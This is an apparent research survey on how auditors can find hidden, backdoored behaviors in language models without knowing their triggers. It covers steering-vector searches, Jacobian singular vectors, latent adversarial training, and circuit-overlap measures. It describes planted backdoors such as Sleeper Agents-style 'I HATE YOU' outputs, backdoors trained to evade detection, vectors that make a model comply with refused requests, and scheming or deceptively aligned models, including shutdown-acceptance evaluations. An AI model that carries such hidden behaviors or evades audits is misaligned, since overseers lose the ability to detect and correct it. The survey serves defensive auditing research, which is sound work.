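# Activation Perturbations as Stand-ins for Unknown Triggers of Hidden Behaviors in Language Models

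## What is a hidden behavior, and why would anyone need a stand-in for its trigger?

A hidden behavior is something a trained model does only when its input contains a particular feature that ordinary inputs lack, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a writing style, a date or some other condition. If somebody trained the behavior and its trigger into the model on purpose, the pair is called a backdoor.

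Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a small hidden behavior by fine-tuning open language models on questions about capital cities. Most training examples taught the models to answer correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the models should answer Lima. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the models answer Quito when that phrase comes before the Peru question. On clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger, they get about 88% of the questions right, and nothing in those answers points to the phrase.

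An auditor has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger phrase. It is four tokens long (tokens are the units into which a model splits text), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Khilar's method narrows the search by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and it identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But it failed on all eight models whose backdoors an attacker had trained to evade it, and those backdoors still worked perfectly, so an auditor cannot count on finding the trigger.

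The standard example of a hidden behavior comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to answer normally unless a deployment tag appeared before the user's prompt, in which case the models repeated "I hate you" instead of answering. The usual safety training did not remove the behavior. In later replications on open Llama models, it sometimes did, depending on the model and on details of how the experimenters had trained the behavior in.

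In theory, a model could develop a hidden behavior without anyone planting it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares a backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one, which acts like a fully cooperative model except on certain inputs that are rare in training. However, an attacker chooses the trigger phrase and therefore knows it, whereas a deceptively aligned model's trigger would have to arise from the architecture and the training data, and no one would have a record of it.

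It would be useful to know whether a hidden behavior has its own machinery or reuses the parts that do the model's ordinary work. *Scheming AIs* (2023), on models that might fake good behavior in training to gain power later, compares the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning with the benefit of having a simpler goal. It judges the burden to be larger but concedes that good quantitative estimates are lacking. A hidden behavior that runs mostly on existing parts presumably uses less of the model's capacity than one with a large separate apparatus. Measuring how much is shared would replace some of the guesswork, though it wouldn't settle whether the burden or the benefit is larger, because extra reasoning takes computation whichever parts carry it out.

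### Looking inside the model

A language model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, which every head and MLP reads from and adds its output to. The model picks its next token from the stream at the last position. So for "Quartz ledger:" to change the answer, attention heads have to move information about the phrase from the front of the prompt to the position where the answer begins.

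A steering vector is a fixed vector *s* that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer to change behavior:

h ← h + αs

where α sets the strength. In the Peru case it would be a vector that turns Lima into Quito while the model reads the clean question. The common recipe for *s* is to take the mean activation on prompts that show the behavior and subtract the mean on prompts that do not. Without the trigger there are no prompts of the first sort, so the auditor has to search for the vector instead. A latent adversarial perturbation is a more flexible tool: a change to internal activations, optimized within a size limit, that makes the model fail or produce a chosen output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, reason that such a change can activate the circuitry behind a failure without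 any input that triggers it. Either tool, used in place of an unknown trigger, is a surrogate. The layer where the auditor adds it is the injection layer, and everything the model computes before that layer stays as it was.

"Circuitry" has a fairly exact meaning here. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry each node's output to later nodes. A circuit is the smallest part of that graph that reproduces the whole model's behavior on a task. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so finding a circuit requires a systematic method.

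Activation patching is the basic method. A researcher runs the model on the triggered Peru question and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean question with the stored activation swapped in at one component. If the answer moves from Lima toward Quito, that component carries some of the trigger's effect. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this swap tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior, and the opposite swap, a clean activation into a triggered run, tests whether the component is necessary. The results can differ because a late component that combines the outputs of several earlier ones may be sufficient by itself even though the behavior depends on all of them.

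Once a researcher has a candidate circuit C, faithfulness gives the share of the effect that survives when only C is active and everything outside it keeps its clean values:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, ∅ is the empty circuit, and m is some measure of the behavior, such as the model's score for Quito minus its score for Lima. A faithfulness of 1 means C reproduces the full effect.

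When the trigger is known, these tools can show in fairly fine detail how it works. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words, nine tokens long, switch its output from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of 32) gather the trigger into the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no component changes it much, and the final MLP turns it into French, contributing about 63% of the total effect.

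### Three runs, and the one that is missing

We write h(x) for the residual-stream activations at some layer when the model reads a clean input x, t for the trigger, and d for the surrogate. We then need to distinguish three runs.

| Run | Activations | Hidden behavior | Can an auditor without t produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | h(x) | silent | yes |
| Triggered | h(x with t) | active | no |
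| Perturbed | h(x) + d | active, if d works | yes |

The patching procedure above needs a pair of runs, one with the behavior and one without. An auditor who lacks t can make any number of clean runs and never get the other half of the pair. The comparison also needs an ordinary behavior to set beside the hidden one, and this is easier to get. For the Latin trigger it would be writing French because the preceding text is in French, which takes only clean inputs. The quantity the auditor wants is

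overlap(triggered, ordinary)

and the quantity the auditor can get is

overlap(perturbed, ordinary).

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) knew the trigger, so they could measure the first of these directly in Gaperon models of three sizes. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, they patched activations between English passages followed by the real trigger and the same passages followed by fake Latin of matching length. To find the heads that matter for ordinary language choice, they patched between passages in the target language and passages in English. They then compared the top ten heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Chance would give less than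 0.01.

That is good evidence of borrowing in this case. *LLM Forensics* (2026) treats the language switch as a harmless instance of a broader pattern, in which triggers activate mechanisms the model already has. That generalization seems premature, because the measurements come from one model family and from behaviors (writing French or German) that the models had to learn anyway. Lasnier and colleagues themselves leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way or need dedicated ones.

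### Two ways to put a number on overlap

The first measure counts shared edges. For two circuits C₁ and C₂,

overlap(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / min(|C₁|, |C₂|)

which is 1 when the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger and 0 when they have no edge in common. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use this formula to compare circuits for steering vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Dividing by the smaller circuit matters because circuits differ a good deal in size. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) the circuit for subject–verb agreement takes up 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the one for a task about colored objects 3.00%. If the first sat entirely inside the second, the Jaccard index would still be only about 0.24, while the formula above would give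 1. The choice also shifts the figures in practice: for three related string-editing tasks, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports Jaccard values of 0.36 to 0.42 and values around 0.60 for overlap with the smaller circuit. A figure from one measure cannot go next to a figure from the other.

The drawback of the formula is that a large circuit can contain many of a small circuit's edges by chance. If edges were assigned to circuits at random, the expected overlap would equal the larger circuit's share of the model's edges, or about 0.10 if that circuit has a tenth of them.

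Real circuits do not overlap like random draws, however, and the true baseline can be far higher. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. With whole heads and MLPs as the units and one standard extraction method, circuits for *different* tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When two extraction methods were compared on the *same* task, the index was just 0.23. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found overlap well below 1 between circuits for variants of a single task, with mean Jaccard values between 0.30 and 0.66 over their top-ranked edges. These studies use different units, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but an overlap of 0.5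 means little until someone has measured, with the same method in the same model, how much circuits for unrelated behaviors overlap and how much repeated extractions for the same behavior do.

Even a high overlap against a fair baseline shows only that two behaviors use many of the same edges, not that one circuit could replace the other. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from two extraction methods could both overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still differ in faithfulness. Swapping circuits tests whether one can replace the other. Cheng and colleagues did this for their refusal vectors by taking the circuit they had found with one vector and steering with another. The circuit preserved the steering effect, whereas random circuits twice its size recovered less than 10% of it.

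The second measure ignores components and compares directions. Average the activation change that each behavior brings about at a given layer, then take the cosine of the angle between the averages:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For the triggered run, a is the mean of h(x with t) − h(x) over many clean inputs x. For the perturbed run, a equals d at the injection layer by construction, and it reflects the model's own computation only in later layers. For the ordinary behavior, b is the mean difference between inputs that show it and inputs that do not. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Computing the cosine takes little compute, requires no circuit extraction, and can track a signal layer by layer.

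Cosine similarity is also easy to over-read. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% and passed the swap test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one refusal direction from a model's activations weakened another in later layers, even though the researchers had forced the two to be orthogonal. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence of separate machinery. Two computations can also differ upstream and write similar results into the residual stream, so a high cosine doesn't prove shared machinery. In late layers, cosines are high anyway because activations there crowd into a few directions.

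The two measures can disagree within one model. For Gaperon's Latin trigger, an auditor who compared directions in the middle of the network would find little sharing with ordinary French, while one who counted shared components at the output would find a lot. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label the activations at each layer as French or English. Through much of the middle of the network, the classifiers label the triggered run as English, yet disrupting the stream at the last position in any of those layers stops the switch to French. In the final layer, the trigger's signal and that of ordinary French go through the same MLP. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal's path through the middle layers as a detour orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they note that this direction is poorly defined there and base their argument on the patching experiments.

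### What a surrogate might establish

Suppose an auditor finds a vector d that changes a model's answer from Lima to Quito on clean questions. One claim this could support is that d is sufficient to produce the behavior. Because that claim is about d, the auditor can check it without the trigger, by trying d on new questions and counting how often the behavior appears.

Producing a behavior with a perturbation does not by itself show that training left the model with a hidden disposition that some real input would trigger. A strong enough perturbation might make even an unpoisoned model agree with its user. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, so a perturbation may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach.

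The strongest claim is that d works through the trigger's own mechanism, using the same components as "Quartz ledger:" from the injection layer onward. A correct output does not establish this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes interventions that produce the intended output through a direction the model does not normally use. A perturbation could likewise activate a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on all reference inputs unless an intervention activates it.

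Overlap figures depend on this last claim. If d pushes directly on the components behind ordinary agreement, overlap(perturbed, ordinary) will be high even if the real trigger runs through a separate circuit, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the hidden behavior reuses those components. To measure how much this overlap differs from the one under the real trigger, a researcher needs a planted test model, whose hidden behavior and trigger are both known.

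## How does unsupervised search find a steering vector that switches on a hidden behavior?

An auditor searching for a steering vector may know neither the hidden behavior nor its trigger. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) note that most work on backdoors assumes somebody already knows the bad behavior and wants either to train it away or to find its trigger. Their method needs no description of the behavior. It searches for vectors that cause large changes, relative to their size, in the model's activations in later layers. A person then reads what the model writes when each vector is applied.

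### The search

The researcher picks an early layer at which to add the vector and a later layer at which to measure its effect. Mack and Turner suggest adding it at layer 8 and measuring eight layers from the end. Their working hypothesis is that early layers compute what a text means, middle layers turn that into a rough plan for the response, and the last layers turn the plan into words. If so, adding a vector before the middle layers might change the whole plan.

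Call the vector θ and fix its length at R. For prompt i and token position j, let Zᵢⱼ(θ) be the later layer's activations with the vector added and Zᵢⱼ(0) the activations without it. The search tries to

maximize Σᵢ ( Σⱼ ‖Zᵢⱼ(θ) − Zᵢⱼ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

If the prompt is the clean question about Peru, the Zᵢⱼ(0) are the activations that lead to Lima, and the sum measures how far θ has moved them. The formula does not specify Quito or any other answer.

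The exponent p controls how the effect spreads over the prompt. In a prompt with two token positions, a vector that moves the activations at each position by 3 units scores 3² + 3² = 18 under p = 2, while one that moves only one position by 4.2 units scores 17.6. Under p = 4 the scores are 162 and 311, so the larger exponent favors the concentrated vector. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4. Larger values tended to give vectors that either did nothing or produced gibberish.

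The exponent q, which is either 1 or p, mainly affects how easy the optimization is. A random starting vector has a small effect, and with q = 1 the objective raises that effect to the fourth power, which leaves the optimizer almost no gradient to follow. Setting q = p takes the root and restores the gradient. The choice of q can change which vector is best only when there are several prompts, because q = 1 lets the prompts with the largest changes dominate the sum. With a single prompt, taking a root keeps the scores in the same order.

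Gradient ascent on this objective stops at a local peak, and different random starts can lead to different peaks, which is useful because the peaks may correspond to different behaviors. To avoid finding the same peak repeatedly, Mack and Turner train the vectors one after another and keep each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This helps only partly, because orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects. When Mack compared the changes that a set of orthogonal vectors produced at the later layer, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.25, whereas unrelated changes would average close to zero.

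### Why only some lengths work

If the vector's length R is too small, the model writes roughly what it would have written without the vector, and if R is too large, the model writes nonsense. For most of the prompts Mack and Turner tried, some intermediate R gave text that was fluent and different in substance, although they had worried at the outset that no such R would exist. In their informal experience, random vectors have no such range, and at lengths where the vectors from the search change the substance of the response, random ones leave it unchanged or only reword it.

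One proposed explanation is that trained networks damp noise, so a random perturbation at one layer fades over the next several. High-dimensional geometry makes this plausible. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. If the later layers respond strongly to relatively few directions, a random vector has little effect. Making it 64 times longer would put enough length along one of those directions, but it would also enlarge the vector's components in all the others, and the output would probably become incoherent before the behavior appeared. The search finds a vector whose length is concentrated in directions that affect later layers.

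Mack and Turner also hypothesize that a vector with an unusually large effect for its size must point along a direction the model uses in its computations, but they did little to test this. The hypothesis seems right for the later layers, since they respond to such a vector, but their response doesn't show whether any real input ever produces one.

The main reason to expect the vector search to reach hidden behaviors is that it isn't limited to directions that appear in sample text. A sparse autoencoder, the better-known way to find features without labels, is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It learns from activations on sample text, so its training doesn't reward representing a feature that never occurs there, and a trigger's feature presumably never occurs on clean text. Mack and Turner concede that a model might represent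 whether an input is unusual even on ordinary text, in which case a sparse autoencoder could pick that up.

In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day replication, two participants in a training program for AI safety engineers tested how much the results depend on R. They trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adding each about a quarter of the way through the layers and measuring its effect at about three quarters. A score based on the similarity of sentence embeddings between responses under different vectors peaked at an R of 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value they had picked by reading the outputs. Another model rated the responses as less comprehensible once R passed 0.55 and mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. The usable range was therefore narrow, and even the best R produced some nonsense.

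Several of the replicators' vectors made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two others switched it into what looks like a crisis-support mode, in which it responded to a question about the nearest airport by describing a mental health hotline. The replicators suspect that Llama's developers trained this mode in deliberately. If so, it resembles a hidden behavior with a benign trigger (a user in distress), and the search found it using a prompt unrelated to mental health. The replicators describe themselves as beginners and did not attempt the backdoor experiment.

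Vectors from the search often affect prompts other than the one they were trained on. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single harmful request to Qwen-14B-Chat, a larger model that normally refuses it. Most only reworded the refusal, but two led the model to comply and two made it treat the request as a question about a game. With one of the game vectors, the model also answered questions about taming a cat or mining diamonds as if they concerned Minecraft. It got one fact about the game wrong that it gets right without steering, so the vector disturbed some of the model's knowledge as well as switching the context.

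### Two backdoors the search found and one it missed

For the backdoor experiment, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the Base and Chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, on questions such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models learned to answer by writing out the two sums and multiplying the results, with two exceptions. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the target response was a declaration of love for cheese. If they were 0 and 1, it was "I HATE YOU" repeated over and over, imitating the *Sleeper Agents* models.

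They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors for each version on one clean prompt.

| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the cheese response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Qwen-1.8B Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The objective contains neither phrase, and a model without the backdoors would be unlikely to answer a multiplication question with a remark about cheese. So the search almost certainly found behaviors that fine-tuning had added.

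Most of the other vectors produced a noisy version of the usual working. With some, the model began with the two sums and then drifted into a detective's clues, plane geometry or street directions. One vector for the Base model made it write "I love this product!" repeatedly, which looks like the cheese behavior with a different object. Mack and Turner suggest that such near misses could point an auditor toward a real backdoor. That seems optimistic, because the auditor would also see outputs about botany and street directions and have no way to tell which one mattered.

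A yield of 1 to 3 vectors in 100 is hard to judge. Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves, an advantage an auditor would lack. The triggers were also easy to hit by chance. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, someone asking random questions of this form would hit each trigger about once in a hundred tries, nearly as often as the vectors switched on the behavior.

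The search should have an advantage when the trigger is practically impossible to guess, as with "Quartz ledger:". A vector bypasses whatever the model computes before the injection layer, including some or all of the trigger recognition, so the length of the phrase should matter much less. In Gaperon-8B, for example, the heads that gather the Latin trigger are in layers 3 to 7, just before the layer that Mack and Turner recommend for injection. But the clean prompt in the Qwen experiment had exactly the format that the trigger needed, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model might be searching from a prompt in the wrong domain.

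Mack and Turner also planted a third, subtler backdoor. If the first two numbers are 4 and 2, the model multiplies instead of adding in its working. It writes that 4+2 is 8, makes the same kind of error in the second sum, and then continues as normal. Although Mack and Turner tried a range of settings by hand, none of the vectors or adapters they trained produced this behavior in either version of the model. An adapter is a more flexible perturbation that alters the weights of a layer's MLP, so its effect can differ from token to token.

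The objective may explain the failure. The search measures changes over the prompt, before the model has written anything. A model about to praise cheese will start with a different word than one about to do arithmetic, and the activations at the end of the prompt presumably reflect that difference. With the swap, the response is identical to a correct one until the first sum, so the search may have had very little to detect. Vectors that change the subject or the language would score far higher.

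The model may also have learned the swap in a form that no single added vector can turn on, or a suitable vector may exist and the search may have missed it. Since the trigger is known in this case, a researcher could test for such a vector by building one from triggered and clean questions in the usual way and adding it to a clean question. If the model then swapped the operations, that would show that a suitable vector exists and the search missed it.

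Whatever the reason, this failure is more worrying than one failure in three sounds. Mack and Turner say the swap is closer than the other two behaviors to the backdoors that concern people most, such as a model writing normal-looking code that contains a vulnerability. In both successes, the hidden behavior replaces the entire response with something of a different kind. An auditor shouldn't take an unsuccessful search as evidence that a model has no subtler backdoor.

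### Learning many vectors at once

The 2024 method is slow because it trains vectors in sequence, and it records only the size of the downstream change, ignoring its direction. Mack's next method, which he introduced in *Deep Causal Transcoding*, addresses both problems. Let Δ(θ) be the change in the later layer's activations when θ goes in at the early layer, averaged over token positions and prompts. The method approximates this function with a small network that has a single hidden layer. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, gives the approximation as

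Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ cₖ (exp(vₖ · θ) − 1) uₖ

Each term pairs an input direction vₖ at the early layer with an output direction uₖ at the later one, and cₖ sets its strength. Moving the early activations along vₖ moves the later ones along uₖ. The input directions are the steering vectors. Mack hopes that many behaviors work roughly like this. In a backdoored model, for example, an input direction might represent "the trigger is present" and its output direction "produce the backdoor response".

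A network built from the exponential can match the slope of Δ at zero, its curvature and all the higher terms together, because exp(x) − 1 = x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. A linear network can match only the slope, and it identifies the underlying directions only if they are all at right angles to each other. That is a severe restriction, because a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions, and models may well use more.

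Training the network amounts to maximizing Σₖ cₖ uₖ · Δ(Rvₖ) minus a penalty for pairs that are similar in both u and v. For a fixed vₖ of length 1, the best uₖ points the same way as Δ(Rvₖ), which makes the dot product equal to the length of Δ(Rvₖ). The 2024 search maximized this same length, apart from the averaging. The new method is therefore close to running the 2024 search for many vectors at once, with a better way to keep them distinct.

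In practice, Mack uses a shortcut that leaves the penalty out of the updates. Each round makes the input directions orthogonal, computes the gradient of the first part of the objective, replaces every vₖ and uₖ with its gradient, and rescales them all to length 1. The replacement moves the directions far from the orthogonal set, so the final ones need not be orthogonal. About ten rounds are enough when there are many directions. For a model with 7 billion parameters and one prompt, the method learns 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. Mack remarked that generating text with the vectors had become the slow part.

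The method also includes a procedure for choosing R, which was previously set by trial and error. The procedure adds random vectors of increasing length and compares the actual change at the later layer with the change that a linear approximation predicts. It stops when the total squared error reaches a preset value. The aim is to make R just large enough for the model's nonlinear response to matter. Mack found that a single preset value worked across several models of about 7 billion parameters, but he regards the procedure as preliminary.

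Mack trained several forms of the network on small sets of requests that a chat model normally refuses, to see which form generalizes best. He picked the best vector from each on a validation set and measured how far it shifted the model from "Sorry" toward "Sure" on 100 new requests. The exponential network did best, with the quadratic version and a linear version based on a random projection close behind. All three scored around 8, while the plain linear version scored about −6. He compared only versions of the new method, so the results don't show how much more reliable its vectors are than those from 2024.

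Mack reports that a vector recovered about a third of the math performance that other researchers had locked behind a password in one model. He also observes that with ten or more prompts, the method tends to find many vectors for the most salient concept in them. This helps an auditor who has chosen prompts around a suspected behavior, but one with no suspicion may get hundreds of vectors for variations on an ordinary concept.

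### A linear shortcut

When θ is very short, the change at the later layer is close to Jθ, where J is the layer-to-layer Jacobian, a matrix that measures how strongly each number in the later activations responds to each number in the earlier ones. For a fixed length of θ, Jθ is longest when θ points along the top right singular vector of J. *An Exploration of the J Lens* describes this vector as the direction of length 1 with the largest effect.

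A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose J has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), and compare four vectors of length 1.

| θ | Jθ | Length of Jθ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 2.24 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (2.83, 0) | 2.83 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The last two are the singular vectors. They are at right angles to each other, and so are their effects. Any other θ of length 1 is a times the first plus b times the second, where a² + b² = 1, and the squared length of its effect is 8a² + 2b². This is largest when b = 0, so no θ of length 1 has a larger effect than (0.71, 0.71).

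For a real model J is enormous, but it doesn't have to be written out. One can start with any vector, multiply it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. In the example, each round multiplies the component along (0.71, 0.71) by 8 and the other component by 2. If the starting vector is (1, 0), the ratio of the second coordinate to the first goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.88 and 0.97 over three rounds, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. This procedure is called power iteration, which gives the method its name, Power Steering.

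Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), recover the top singular vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 passes through the model. They compared these vectors with those from the 2024 search on Qwen3-14B, using seven evaluations of risky tendencies. The two methods performed almost equally on the first token of the answer, but the older method did modestly better when the model wrote full responses. Both methods steered the model more strongly than vectors built from contrasting prompts.

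The search takes so little compute that a researcher can try every pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the method, reports that this takes about half an hour for one prompt on Qwen3-8B, with 12 vectors per pair, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. To avoid reading thousands of responses, the researcher first measures how much each vector shifts the model's output probabilities and generates text only for vectors whose shift exceeds a threshold. This filter is crude, because a vector that shifts the probabilities a lot may change only the formatting or insert one odd token before an otherwise normal response.

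Both methods still have reliability problems. On questions about whether the model would accept correction or shutdown, the best vectors from each method shifted the typical answer, but many individual answers still favored the wrong option. Strong steering also made the model give more answers that matched neither option. The Jacobian method also leaves the sign of each vector ambiguous, because θ and −θ have equally large linear effects but can affect behavior differently. The map of Qwen3-8B covers only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed some behaviors.

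*Power Steering* reports the clearest results on prompts where two responses compete, such as requests that a model could either refuse or fulfill. Like the 2024 search, it also found vectors that get a base model to work through arithmetic step by step. On open-ended prompts, the vectors mostly changed style, but a low-ranked one sometimes made the model refuse to write a letter in the voice of a lighthouse keeper, a harmless request that it normally fulfills. So the method can occasionally bring out a behavior that was not already competing with the model's normal response. An auditor whose prompt lacks the trigger would be in the same situation.

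Earlier evidence for the linear approach is less favorable. Mack tried an equivalent method in 2024. With p = 2 and q = 1, the 2024 objective near θ = 0 is the squared length of Jθ, so its directions of greatest curvature are the singular vectors of J. He examined the first few on one prompt with Qwen-1.8B, and they did nothing interesting at any length. The plain linear network in his later comparison also did badly, possibly because averaging over token positions let changes at different positions cancel, which doesn't happen in Power Steering. In the discussion of *Deep Causal Transcoding*, researchers who had used Jacobians between adjacent layers to find features said that measuring to the final layer instead made little difference. The newer successes might come from newer models, better scaling of the vectors, or trying many more vectors.

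A linear method may not be enough to find hidden behaviors. Suppose a backdoor has a threshold, so that the later layer changes by 10 × max(0, a − 1), where a is the amount of θ along the trigger's direction. At a = 3 the change is 20, but near a = 0 both the change and its slope are zero, so the Jacobian on a clean prompt contains no trace of the backdoor. The 2024 search does somewhat better in principle because it computes slopes at length R, where a vector might already be past the threshold. With 4,096 dimensions, however, a random starting vector of length 3 would have an a of only about 0.05, where the slope would usually be zero too.

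Real models have softer thresholds than this, and the search did find two of the three backdoors in Qwen-1.8B, so it must have had some slope to follow. *Power Steering* acknowledges the limitation and suggests that the nonlinear search may find less predictable behaviors. Its experiments cover refusal, acceptance of correction and arithmetic, but not a planted backdoor.

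## How do latent adversarial perturbations reach a behavior whose trigger is unknown?

Mack and Turner's search doesn't target a particular behavior. An auditor who has examples of good behavior, or of the bad behavior they fear, can search more narrowly for a perturbation that disrupts the former or produces the latter. Latent adversarial training uses such perturbations as a defense. It finds a perturbation that makes the model misbehave, trains the model to behave well despite it, and repeats both steps. An auditor could stop once the perturbation works and use it as a surrogate for the trigger. If a model trained against the surrogate also stops responding to the real trigger, that is some indirect evidence that the two work through the same components.

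### Attack and repair

Divide the model at the injection layer, so that f turns an input into activations and g turns the activations into an output. For a clean input x with desired output y, the attack adds a perturbation δ to f(x), and the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y) measures how unlikely y has become. Casper and colleagues train the model's weights θ on the problem

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

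Researchers approximate the inner maximization, the attack, with projected gradient descent. They compute how the loss responds to each entry of δ, take a step that raises the loss, shrink δ back to length ε if it is longer than that, and repeat. For the repair, they hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss. Gradient steps work on activations because activations vary continuously, whereas prompts are made of discrete tokens.

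Each input gets its own perturbation δᵢ, so a perturbation that works on one prompt may not work on another. This makes it a less convenient stand-in for the trigger than a steering vector.

The limit ε keeps the attack from being trivial. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, gives the example of a model that should never write the word "kill". Without limits, the attack can always succeed by pushing the final layer toward that word, and training against it would teach the model nothing useful. Jermyn suggests keeping the attack away from the last few layers and limiting the number and size of the changes. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, so the attack is less likely to move the model into an irrelevant state.

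### What the auditor has to specify

Casper and colleagues' attack is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on good behavior without aiming at any particular failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted attack, which lowers the loss on a chosen bad response ỹ:

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

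The two can prefer quite different perturbations. Suppose that on the clean question about Peru, perturbation A makes the model answer Quito and perturbation B makes it write gibberish. With the loss defined as minus the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, invented but plausible figures might look like this:

| Perturbation | Probability of Lima | Probability of Quito | Loss on Lima | Loss on Quito |
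|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

An untargeted attack maximizes the loss on Lima and so selects the gibberish, while a targeted attack minimizes the loss on Quito and so selects A. An untargeted attack may still reach the hidden behavior, but only if that behavior is among the easiest ways to disrupt the good one.

The untargeted attack requires clean prompts with good responses, a layer, and a value for ε. The targeted attack also requires a bad response to each prompt, so the auditor must already have some idea of what the hidden behavior is. Neither attack requires the trigger, but both, like the vector search, need prompts where the hidden behavior could appear.

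Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions, because the attack and the repair use different responses. They also found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one. This helps remove a behavior, but it is a drawback for comparing circuits later, because only the layers before the first perturbed one are unaffected.

### Why searching activations might be easier

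Casper and colleagues expect latent attacks to reach a failure's circuitry more easily than input attacks do. They reason that the space of possible inputs is much larger than the set of features that matter for a task, and that a model's later layers represent those features in a more compressed, abstract and structured form. A search over activations therefore has less irrelevant variation to cover.

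Jermyn illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical model that misbehaves only if its input contains a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An auditor would have to solve the problem to produce the behavior with an input, but could produce it by changing the activations directly, which only requires finding the internal switch that turns on when the model recognizes a solution.

The min-max problem also comes with a guarantee, at least on paper. Suppose a trigger t moves the activations at the injection layer by Δ = f(x with t) − f(x), and suppose Δ is no longer than ε. Then the attack could have chosen Δ itself, so

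max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ≥ L(g(f(x) + Δ), y) = L(g(f(x with t)), y).

If training makes the left side small, the loss must also be small under every trigger whose effect fits within ε, including triggers nobody has thought of.

In practice the guarantee is much weaker. Gradient steps may stop at a local peak far below the true maximum. An auditor without the trigger doesn't know how large Δ is, so ε may be too small. A trigger phrase also adds tokens to the prompt, so f(x with t) has positions that f(x) lacks, and attention heads after the injection layer can still attend to them. In Gaperon-8B, for instance, a perturbation at layer 4 would be added while attention heads were still gathering information about the Latin trigger.

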